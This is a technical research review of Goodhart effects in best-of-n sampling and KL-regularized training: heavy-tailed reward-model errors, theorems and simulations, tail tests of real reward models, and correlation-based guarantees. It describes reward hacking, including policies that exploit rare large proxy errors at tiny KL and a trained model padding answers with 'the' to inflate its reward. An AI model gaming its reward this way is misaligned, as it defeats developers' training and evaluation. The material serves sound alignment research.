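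*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n directly for a bounded true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the error is independent, the outcome depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at large values. This slope measures how much less likely a high score becomes when one more unit of it has to come from error.

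For normal errors the slope keeps increasing, and best-of-n approaches the maximum true reward. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, the slope is constant and the true reward levels off. With a Laplace scale of 1 and a base model that is right half the time, accuracy approaches 73%. For Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors the slope goes to zero, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality, and accuracy falls back to 50%.

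The return to the base average can be slow. For a Student-t error, whose tail index equals its degrees of freedom ν, the remaining gain shrinks like n^(−1/ν). With three degrees of freedom and a base model that is right half the time, accuracy peaks at about 73% at n = 11, then falls to roughly 66% at n = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 54% at 10,000. The peak comes at n = 5 with one degree of freedom and at n = 22 to 24 with five. Gui and colleagues found that tripling the scale of the error hardly changed the n at which accuracy peaks, although it does lower the peak accuracy.

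Kwa and colleagues found the same rise and fall in simulations, but with later peaks. They gave the true reward twice the standard deviation of the error (where the error had one), which should delay the peak, and ran best-of-n up to n = 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it rose and then declined, and in five of the six cases the decline began at an n between 100 and 1,000. With Lévy errors, which have a tail index of 1/2, the true reward never rose noticeably above the base average.

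A run can therefore look safe up to the largest n tested even if the decline starts just beyond it. In simulations up to n = 512, Gui and colleagues found no decline with 30 degrees of freedom, although in theory one must eventually occur. A rare fault can be missed in the same way. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score with a heavy-tailed error and all the others get normal errors. At n = 1,000, the fault can change the average true reward by at most 0.1% of its range, but as n goes to infinity, it makes the average return completely to the base average. Gui and colleagues prove that no best-of-n curve measured up to a finite n can rule out such a return.

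### What it takes to end up worse than the base model

In all these results, the worst outcome is losing the gain in true reward over the base model. If V and X are independent, best-of-n cannot make the average true reward worse than the base model's at any n, however heavy the tail is. At every threshold, a better answer is at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the answers that pass are at least as good on average as the base model's. Best-of-n is a mixture of thresholds, so the same holds for it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that introduced the threshold analysis, also explains that true reward cannot go to minus infinity under its assumptions.

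Best-of-n does actual harm only if errors are larger or more variable among bad answers than among good ones, and in that case the errors don't need heavy tails. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. But if the base model is right half the time, an answer that scores 6 is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as right, and an answer that scores 8 is about 11,000 times as likely. As n grows, best-of-n returns a wrong answer almost every time.

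Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If the error is normal with mean zero, but its standard deviation depends on the true reward, the true reward of the best-of-n answer converges to the level at which the standard deviation is largest. If that level is below the base average, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse than picking an answer at random. They simulated six settings in which the error varied most for the worst answers. By n = 512, the true reward had clearly fallen from its peak in four of them, and in the most severe case it was below the base average. In one of the four, the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

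Heavy tails make this kind of dependence more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, and only the heaviness of its tail varies. In this case, the expected true reward goes to minus infinity as selection gets stronger. A developer could therefore confirm that the reward model is unbiased and equally noisy on good and bad answers, and still miss the problem.

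*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes the error depend more directly on the true reward. The true reward is exponentially distributed, and the error is roughly exponential with a rate equal to the true reward, so poor answers get the largest errors. If the true reward has mean 1, the overall error has a power-law tail, and answers with an error of 99 have an average true reward of only 0.02. Strong selection therefore drives the true reward towards its minimum of zero, well below the base average of 1.

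Dependence between the error and the true reward can also remove the gain without pushing the average true reward below where it started. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold goes back to zero as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors.

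Independence is thus a strong assumption, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a later forum post in the same line of work, calls it the weakest part of the threshold analysis. Kwa and colleagues suggest two ways it could fail. Answers with large errors may have features that people dislike, and raising the error can use up resources that quality needs. For example, an answer of limited length that uses words to flatter the user has fewer left to address the question.

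## Why does the same KL limit fail to protect against other policies?

A policy can make a few answers far more likely than the base policy does and still have a small KL, provided it returns them rarely enough. Best-of-n can't do this, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely. When the proxy error is heavy-tailed, policies without such a limit can exploit far more error than best-of-n does at the same KL.

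### Two policies at 3.6 nats

Best-of-100 has a KL of 3.62 nats and a chi-squared of 49.25. Now take a policy that behaves like the base model 90% of the time and otherwise returns one particular answer, which the base model writes with probability 7.7 × 10^−18. Its KL is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / (7.7 × 10^−18)) + 0.9 × ln 0.9 = 3.71 − 0.09 = 3.62 nats.

Its chi-squared is about 0.1² / (7.7 × 10^−18), or 1.3 × 10^15.

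The favored answer has a density ratio of about 1.3 × 10^16, but KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 37.

How much the second policy raises the average error depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a base-model draw has probability 7.7 × 10^−18 of exceeding the favored answer's error. If errors are normal, the favored answer's error is about 8.5 standard deviations above the mean. Returning that answer 10% of the time raises the average error by 0.85 standard deviations, less than the 2.5 from best-of-100. If errors follow a Pareto distribution with index 3 and scale 1, the favored answer's error is about 506,000, so the second policy raises the average by about 50,000, compared with 4.8 for best-of-100.

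### Raising the average error at almost no KL

The second policy doesn't even need 3.6 nats. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as one likes. The proof constructs it as follows, with the original mean set to zero:

1. Pick a number c and a threshold t above c. Raise the total probability of errors above t to c/t, and scale down everything else so that the probabilities sum to 1. Within each of the two groups, the relative probabilities stay the same.
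2. Errors above t average more than t, so giving them probability c/t raises the mean by at least about (c/t) × t = c. The exact lower bound is c − t × P(X > t), and the subtracted term vanishes as t grows because the original mean is finite.
3. The density ratio takes only two values, so KL has two terms. The term for errors below t goes to zero. The term for errors above t is at most (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)).
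4. By the definition of a heavy tail, P(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−st) for any positive s, however small. The logarithm is then below st, and the whole term is below cs. Since s can be as small as one likes, KL goes to zero.

The last step depends on the tail of the error distribution. For an exponential error with mean 1, ln(1/P(X > t)) equals t, so the KL term stays near c however large t is. For a normal error, the KL term grows with t.

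For a Pareto error with index 3, take c = 1 and t = 1,000. The base model's error exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers, and the new policy's does so once in a thousand. The average error doubles from 1.5 to 3.0, but the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats. Someone who read 100 of the new policy's answers would have a 90% chance of seeing none with an error above 1,000.

If c grows slowly with t, the average error rises without limit while KL still goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t error, raising the probability of errors above t to t^(−0.8). Doing the same with the Pareto error at t = 10^10 raises the average error by 150, at a KL of about 0.0000005 nats.

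Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, studied the same problem in financial risk, where an analyst asks how large the expected loss could be under any model close to the preferred one. They show that if the preferred model is log-normal or has a power-law tail, every KL limit above zero allows models with an infinite mean. For example, replacing 1% of the draws from a Pareto distribution of index 3 with draws from a Pareto distribution of index 1 makes the mean infinite, yet the KL is below 0.01 nats.

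### From numbers to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues connects the two, relying on the facts that adding a chosen token to the text involves no further randomness and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof multiplies the probability of each complete answer by one of two factors, depending on whether the answer's proxy reward is above t. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the new and original distributions is the same over answers as over rewards. The next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution are its conditional probabilities given the text so far.

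If the proxy reward has a finite mean and a heavy tail under the base model, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some language-model policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence from the base model below that limit. The usual training objective, average proxy reward minus β times KL, therefore has no maximum for any penalty coefficient β. This theorem doesn't assume that error and true reward are independent.

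The average true reward under these policies depends on how heavy the true reward's own tail is. By Theorem 2, a small KL allows only a small change in the average of any quantity that is light-tailed under the base model. For example, if the true reward is normal with standard deviation σ, the KL bound from the previous section limits the change in its average to σ × √(2 × KL). In the Pareto example, this limit is 0.16σ at t = 1,000 and 0.007σ at t = 1,000,000.

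Corollary 1 combines the two theorems to show that when the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can go to infinity while KL goes to zero and the average true reward approaches the base model's. The tiny KL prevents a large loss in true reward, but the rising proxy reward no longer indicates any improvement. This protection requires the true reward to have a light lower tail. If that tail is heavy, Theorem 1 applied to the negative of the true reward implies that policies with negligible KL can have arbitrarily low average true reward.

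Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, in which the true reward V and the error X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and training finds the best policy under a KL penalty. The average true reward then goes to infinity as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues leave the independence of V and X out of the theorem's statement but list it as an assumption in their discussion. The assumption is needed because if X were always −2V, the proxy would be −V, and training would push the true reward down.

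Independence helps when rewards are normally distributed. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^((V+X)/β), up to a constant. This factor splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), so V and X stay independent, and the true reward V rises as if training had optimized V directly. If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at a KL of 3.6 nats raises the proxy by 3.8 and the true reward by 1.9.

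### When a chi-squared cap helps

The chi-squared of the Theorem 1 construction follows from the same two density ratios. For a Pareto error with index a, the probability of exceeding t is t^(−a), so

chi-squared ≈ (c/t)² / t^(−a) = c² × t^(a−2),

leaving out terms that vanish as t grows. The table uses the exact values with c = 1.

| Tail index | t | Rise in average error | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
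|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.48 | 10,000 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.50 | 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 10^12 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 2.68 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 2.90 | 32 | 0.0025 | 0.030 |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 3.00 | 1,000 | 0.000006 | 0.001 |

With an index of 3, chi-squared grows in proportion to t while KL shrinks to zero. A chi-squared cap of 50, about the value for best-of-100, rules out all three policies. It also rules out every other policy that raises the average error by more than 6.1, because the Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies to any policy.

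With an index of 1.5, chi-squared also goes to zero. The failure is more obvious with a larger c. With c = 1,000 and t = 10^14, the average error rises by about 3,000 at a chi-squared of 0.1. Best-of-100 has a chi-squared almost 500 times as large but raises the average error by only 55.

The dividing line is a tail index of 2, where the variance becomes infinite. At exactly 2, this construction's chi-squared levels off at c², so a cap on chi-squared limits c. But a policy can still raise the average error without limit under the same cap by spreading the extra probability over the whole tail. If its density ratio rises linearly with the error up to some ceiling, the average error rises by at least the square root of chi-squared times the standard deviation of the error clipped at that ceiling. That standard deviation grows without limit as the ceiling rises.

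The same dividing line follows from a result of Kruse and colleagues, who work out which power-law tails lie within a finite distance of a given one, for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. Tails with an index above a/2 have a finite chi-squared divergence from a distribution with index a. Since the mean is infinite at an index of 1, a distribution with an infinite mean can be at a finite chi-squared divergence if a is below 2. For example, a Pareto distribution with index 1 has a chi-squared divergence of only 1/3 from one with index 1.5.

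### The limit that protects best-of-n

A cap on the density ratio still limits the average error when the error's tail index is below 2, as long as the error has a finite mean. If no answer can become more than C times as likely as it was under the base model, the average error is at most C times the average size of the error under the base model.

The worst policy under such a cap returns only the fraction 1/C of base-model answers with the largest errors, each C times as often as the base model does. Kruse and colleagues note that its average error is the conditional value at risk, a standard measure of tail losses in finance. For C = 100, this average exceeds the base model's by 5.5 with a Pareto index of 3 and by 62 with an index of 1.5. Best-of-100 exceeds it by 4.8 and 55, so it is close to the worst policy the cap allows.

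An early proposal for AI systems used this kind of limit. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers", which choose at random from the top fraction of a base distribution instead of taking the best option. The proposal was a response to goals that leave something out, such as a goal to make money on the stock market that doesn't include avoiding a crash.

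Selecting one of n draws, as best-of-n does, can make an answer at most n times as likely. A selection rule would therefore need at least 1.3 × 10^16 draws to return the rare answer from the 3.6-nat example 10% of the time. Matching the Pareto policy with index 3 and t = 1,000 would take at least a million draws, even though that policy's KL is only 0.013 nats.

This protection comes from the sampling procedure and can't be inferred from the KL value. A policy with a KL of 3.62 nats could have a largest ratio of 100 or 10^16.

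A policy built from best-of-n can be dangerous if n has no limit. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, a system runs best-of-n with probability 1/ln n and otherwise returns a single draw. Its KL stays below 1 nat for every n. At n = 10^9, it raises the average of a Pareto error with index 3 by about 65, over ten times as much as best-of-100 does at 3.6 nats. For heavy tails lighter than the Pareto's, Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary best-of-n raises the average reward by at most a power of ln n, and they conclude that it avoids the severe failure possible under a KL limit.

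### Would training find such a policy?

These theorems show that harmful policies exist within a KL limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe the low-KL policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both grow, and the true reward might then grow too.

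They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value. In their informal argument, a policy can adjust the general quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once rare, enormous errors supply most of the average proxy reward, exploiting them less often would reduce that reward a lot, while lowering quality would reduce it only a little. So they expect training to sacrifice quality to stay within the KL limit. It seems plausible to me that training would push the policy in this direction, but they don't prove it.

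Zhang and colleagues made a reward artificially heavy-tailed by raising a small reward model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 (keeping the sign). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward and used a stronger reward model as the judge. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under penalties based on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, it rose and mostly levelled off. The transformation preserves the ranking of answers, so it would not have changed which answer best-of-n picks.

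The experiment is weaker evidence for Theorem 1 than it may look, because the collapse came as KL grew, whereas the theorem concerns policies whose KL goes to zero. The runs also used the same penalty coefficient for every Rényi order. Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, so the higher-order penalties were at least as strong for any given policy, which may explain some of the stability.

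Laidlaw and colleagues found little difference between tuned chi-squared and KL penalties when they used an unmodified reward model. They scored true reward with a larger reward model and took the median of five training runs. The best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Scores across the KL runs varied by more than the 0.13 gap between the two medians.

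A bounded proxy reward rules out the infinite limit, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, but a policy can still exploit large finite errors. For the Pareto error cut off at 1,000, reweighting the base model by e^(0.021 × error) gives a policy that reaches the previous section's KL bound of about 180 at the same KL as best-of-100. It does this by returning answers with errors near the maximum about a fifth of the time.

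*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al.) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy's density ratio under a KL penalty with coefficient β can reach the order of e^(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this to about 1 + R/β. At R/β = 10, the two values are roughly 22,000 and 11.

In a worked example from Huang and colleagues, the base model gives a safe answer of middling quality half the time. If the reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, the base model gives each of two rare answers once in 2,000 tries. One rare answer is excellent and the other is worthless, but neither appears in the training data, and the reward model mixes them up. With the penalty coefficient β set to 0.072, the best policy under the KL penalty returns the worthless answer half the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to about 0.4%. Doubling β under KL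 alone lowers it to 3%, but they also construct a harder case in which no KL coefficient does well.

Developers can enforce a bound by clipping the reward, but that can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

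## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

The scores of trained reward models mostly look light-tailed, but the direct tests cover only a few models and measured the proxy reward rather than the proxy error. Even with light tails, best-of-n can fail when wrong answers have more widely spread scores than right ones, which is often the case in larger and newer datasets.

### The first tests

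Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. One was based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts by Llama 7B-chat, each continuing from five random tokens.

They examined the scores with Q-Q plots and the Hill estimator. A Q-Q plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points form a straight line. When the reference is exponential, a heavy tail makes the right-hand end of the curve keep getting steeper, while a tail lighter than exponential makes it flatten.

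The Hill estimator assumes that the tail is a power law and estimates its index. If scores above a threshold t have a Pareto tail with index a, the logarithm of score/t has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. Dividing each of the K highest scores by the (K+1)th highest and averaging the logarithms of these ratios therefore gives an estimate of 1/a, with a standard error of about 1/√K times the estimate.

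The estimate depends on K, so analysts plot it for many values of K and look for a flat stretch. A normal distribution doesn't produce one. In a large standard normal sample, the estimate falls from about 0.29 using the top 10% of values to 0.13 using the top 1% and 0.08 using the top 0.1%.

Pythia's scores for random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were also close to normal, with an exponential plot that bent downwards and a Hill estimate that never settled. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range.

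An estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a tail index of 5, for which the chi-squared bound is finite and the KL bound is infinite. It doesn't establish a heavy tail, because a normal sample also gives 0.20 at some K, and adding a constant to every score changes the estimate without changing which answer best-of-n returns. Kwa and colleagues considered the estimate consistent with a light tail. They also gave more weight to the Llama texts, because a chat model is a more realistic base model than a random token generator.

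Their search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. A policy that returned their highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

### From scores to errors

The proxy reward U is the true reward V plus the error X, and these tests measured only U. If V and X are independent, a light upper tail in U does imply one in X. Pick a level v that V reaches at least half the time. Whenever X exceeds x and V reaches v, U exceeds x + v, so

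P(X > x) ≤ 2 × P(U > x + v).

If the true reward is bounded, the conclusion holds even without independence, because the proxy and the error differ by a bounded amount. This includes every task where an answer is either right or wrong.

The inference can fail when the true reward has no lower limit and depends on the error. A reward model that gives a disastrous answer an ordinary score makes a huge error, but that error doesn't show up in the distribution of scores. Best-of-n wouldn't favor such an answer, though, because its score is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues accept that the true reward and the error could both be heavy-tailed and still add up to a light-tailed proxy, but consider this unusual.

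A harder problem is that the tail depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model's scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1/3. Replacing each score s with e^s gives a Pareto distribution with index 3, yet best-of-n still returns the same answers. The size of an error is meaningful only when the proxy and the true reward are on a common scale, and raw reward-model scores don't provide one.

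For tasks with right and wrong answers, Gui and colleagues suggest looking only at the scores of wrong answers. If the score is correctness plus an independent error, a wrong answer's score is just the error. One can then plot the logarithm of the share of wrong answers scoring above s against s. A curve that flattens at high scores indicates a heavy tail.

### Right and wrong answers compared

Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to right and wrong answers to one GSM8K problem. They had drawn about 20,000 answers per problem from Gemma-2-2B. With the best of the four, ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so best-of-n with a large n would pick a right answer. They chose the problem as representative, but it is only one problem, and they didn't estimate a tail index. A pool of that size would also probably miss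 a wrong answer that Gemma writes once in 100,000 tries.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses far more data, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs covering maths, formal proofs and programming. The team scored the answers with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. The main exception was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. Standard extreme-value distributions fitted the scores reasonably well in the one combination of dataset and model the team tested, but these distributions can have either light or power-law tails, so a good fit doesn't show which kind the scores have.

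If both groups have normally distributed scores, and wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger standard deviation, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

In the earlier example of normal scores, with means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the crossover comes at an n of about 7. If wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2, it would come at about 3,000, and at 1.2 it would come at about 5 × 10^21, which is far too many samples to draw in practice. The formula is only a leading-order estimate and doesn't give the exact peak in accuracy, but it shows that a larger variance among wrong answers can severely hurt accuracy or make no practical difference, depending on how much larger it is.

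Gui and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using only the ranking of scores. For 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average accuracy. The top eighth was less accurate than average in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. The six reward models ranged from InternLM2-1.8B to Nemotron-340B, so size alone didn't prevent these failures. One was a Starling 7B model, from the same family as the model whose scores for Llama's texts had looked normal.

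They also tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict where a smaller n would improve accuracy. It did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of the top eighth had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. Only nine of the 130 test cases were positive, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the shape of the score distribution is a poor warning sign by itself.

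The tail also depends on how the developer presents an answer to the reward model. On 500 maths problems with 256 answers each, the 1% of answers that Tulu-3 8B scored highest were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than average. When Gui and colleagues gave the same reward model only the answers, without the question or the usual chat format, the top 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average. When they hid the question but kept the chat format, the top 1% were 4.9 points more accurate than average, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the reversal.

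### Crowding near the maximum score

Hsu and colleagues estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found large differences between prompts. These estimates don't show how often large errors occur, because they call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum.

For a reward r between 0 and 1, they assume that the probability of 1 − r being at most g is about g^(1/κ). Then 1/(1 − r) has a Pareto tail with index 1/κ, so they estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r). A larger κ means more answers have rewards near the maximum.

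A flawless reward model would give nearly every answer to an easy prompt close to full marks, so the prompt would be heavy-tailed in this sense even though the model made no errors. But a reward model that wrongly gives full marks to one answer in 1,000 could produce a light tail, because so few answers score near the top.

The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum score. Suppose the 32 highest scores are all 0.90 and the next is 0.88. With a maximum of 1, the estimate of κ is ln(0.12/0.10), or 0.18. With a maximum of 0.91, it is ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, even though the answers and their ranking are the same.

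Sampling noise is a smaller problem. Hsu and colleagues use the top K = √N scores, so 1,024 answers give K = 32 and a standard error of about 18% of the estimate. They warn that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

### Bounded scores and simple graders

A bounded score can still behave as if its errors were heavy-tailed over the range that n samples reach. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, below 1. Best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever one is among the n draws, which happens 1% of the time at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

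The average error therefore grows almost in proportion to n at first, faster than for a Pareto error with index 3. At n = 1,000, it has risen by 20 standard deviations, close to the chi-squared bound of 22.3. It levels off only when n is several thousand, because the error can't exceed 1.

If a grader only marks answers as pass or fail, whether by fixed rules or a language model's judgment, best-of-n returns a random passing answer when there is one. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and the grader passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises with n and levels off at 69%. The relevant measure of such a grader's errors is how often it passes wrong answers, not a tail index.

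Hand-written rewards with continuous scores can have tails of any weight, including very heavy ones. Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often an answer contained the word "the", then trained Pythia 1B with a KL target of 0.5. The trained model filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

### What a finite sample can show

A sample of 16,000 texts has a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects one text in 5,300, and an 85% chance of missing one that affects one in 100,000. Pooling prompts can also hide faults. If one prompt in 1,000 had heavy-tailed scores, such prompts would supply only about 16 of the 16,000 texts, but best-of-n on any one of them would draw every answer from the heavy-tailed distribution.

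Even a large sample may not be enough to identify the type of tail. A Pareto error with index 3 has a heavier tail than an error that exceeds x with probability e^(−√x), which is one of the lighter heavy tails that Zhang and colleagues study. But the Hill estimate from the top 100 of 10,000 draws averages 0.33 for the Pareto error and 0.37 for the other, with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04.

The distinction makes little difference to best-of-n over the same range. From n = 100 to n = 10,000, the level that one draw in n exceeds grows by a factor of 4.6 for the Pareto error and 4 for the other. From 10,000 to 100 million, it grows by a factor of 22 for the Pareto error and 4 for the other.

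A maximum score also makes no difference until samples begin to reach it. If the Pareto error had a maximum of 1,000, best-of-10,000 sampling would reach it about once in 100,000 runs.

A sample can therefore be good evidence about best-of-n but poor evidence about a trained policy. Best-of-100 takes most of its answers from the top 1% of the base model's answers, and a sample of 16,000 would include about 160 of those. But training can favor answers the base model would almost never write. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, and that their search can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

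## What can be guaranteed about true reward as n grows?

A developer who can't establish the shape of the error's tail can still measure how well the reward model does on the base model's answers. The correlation between proxy and true reward on those answers and the proxy's mean squared error each give a guarantee about true reward. Both guarantees eventually weaken as n grows, because best-of-n concentrates on answers that contributed little to either measurement.

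### From a correlation to a guaranteed gain

If the proxy is the true reward plus an error on the same scale, the gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error. The chi-squared bound limits that rise, so it also gives a minimum gain in true reward. But raw reward-model scores have no fixed scale, so in Theorem 5.1 Laidlaw and colleagues rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model.

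Call the rescaled true reward T and the rescaled proxy P. Their correlation r is the base-model average of P × T, and the theorem assumes it is positive. The proof splits the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder:

1. Let the noise be N = P − rT. Under the base model it averages zero, and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, the average of P is r times the average of T, plus the average of N.
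3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of N is at most √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared.
4. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r,

where each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the base model.

The noise is uncorrelated with the true reward but need not be independent of it. The inequality would still hold if the noise were largest for the worst answers, or if it had a heavy tail with finite variance. The theorem therefore covers the cases in which best-of-n does real harm, unlike results that assume independence.

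Laidlaw and colleagues show that dividing by r does not favor weak proxies, even though a smaller r makes the right-hand side look larger. The guaranteed gain can never exceed √chi-squared times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, a factor that is 0.63 at r = 0.9 and 0.27 at r = 0.5.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

For best-of-n without ties, chi-squared is (n−1)²/(2n−1). If the proxy is normally distributed, its gain is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table gives the result for r = 0.9, which a very good reward model would have. The last column is the gain in true reward if proxy and true reward are jointly normal. The true reward is then r × P plus an independent part that selection doesn't affect, so its gain is r times the proxy gain.

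| n | Proxy gain | Allowance for noise | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.44 | none | 2.11 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.71 standard deviations, at n = 9 or 10, and falls to zero just after n = 57. In the jointly normal case, the true reward keeps rising as n grows. At n = 64 it has gained 2.1 standard deviations, although the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

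A normally distributed proxy gains roughly √(2 ln n), while the allowance for noise grows like the square root of n, so the guaranteed gain in true reward eventually disappears for any correlation r below 1. It is gone by n = 6 when r = 0.5 and by n = 12 when r = 0.7. With r = 0.99, it lasts until n is about 1,070.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the proxy's distribution. If the proxy has a Pareto tail with index 3 and r is still 0.9, best-of-100 raises the proxy by 5.5 standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is 2.7, and the guarantee lasts until n is about 13,000. A heavier tail gives a better guarantee because extreme scores supply much of a heavy-tailed proxy's variance, so a correlation of 0.9 implies that the true reward is usually high on those answers as well. This is a strong assumption, and it is hard to check because a sample contains few such answers.

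### Is the guarantee too cautious?

The gap between 2.1 standard deviations and nothing could mean that the proof is wasteful. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, settle this by working out the exact worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and find the one that gives a policy the lowest gain. In standard deviations of the true reward, that gain is

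r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − (proxy gain)²).

This is higher than Laidlaw and colleagues' figure at small n. With a normal proxy and r = 0.9, it is 0.80 instead of 0.71 at n = 8. But both formulas reach zero at the same point, when the square of the proxy gain equals (1 − r²) × chi-squared. For n above 57, some true reward with a correlation of 0.9 makes best-of-n worse than the base model, so a tighter proof couldn't extend the guarantee.

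Liu and colleagues show that the worst-case true reward is a linear combination of the proxy P and the policy's density ratio w. For best-of-64, it is about 1.10 × P − 0.086 × (w − 1). This rises with the proxy up to about the 94th percentile, where it is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and then falls steeply. It is slightly below the mean at the 99th percentile and 1.7 standard deviations below it at the 99.9th. Best-of-64 gets nearly all its answers from the top 6%, where true reward falls as the proxy rises, so its average true reward is 0.10 standard deviations below the base model's.

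I don't find that shape outlandish, since it is roughly what people mean by reward hacking. It is a worst case because the turn comes exactly in the range of scores that best-of-64 selects. Evidence that quality keeps rising among the top few percent of scores could rule it out, but a correlation over all answers doesn't show that.

### What the correlation has to measure

To use the theorem, a developer needs n, a sample of proxy scores, and an estimate of r. Estimating r requires true-reward labels for some of the base model's answers. With 100 labelled answers and an estimate of 0.9, the usual 95% interval for normal data runs from about 0.85 to 0.93, so the guarantee could run out at any n between about 34 and 95.

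Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to choose r when the true correlation is unknown. They trained policies with several values of r and kept the value with the best worst-case return, which was r = 0.4 in their language-model experiment. They chose this value by tuning, so it doesn't show how good real reward models are. But if the true correlation were 0.4, best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy would have no guarantee beyond n = 3.

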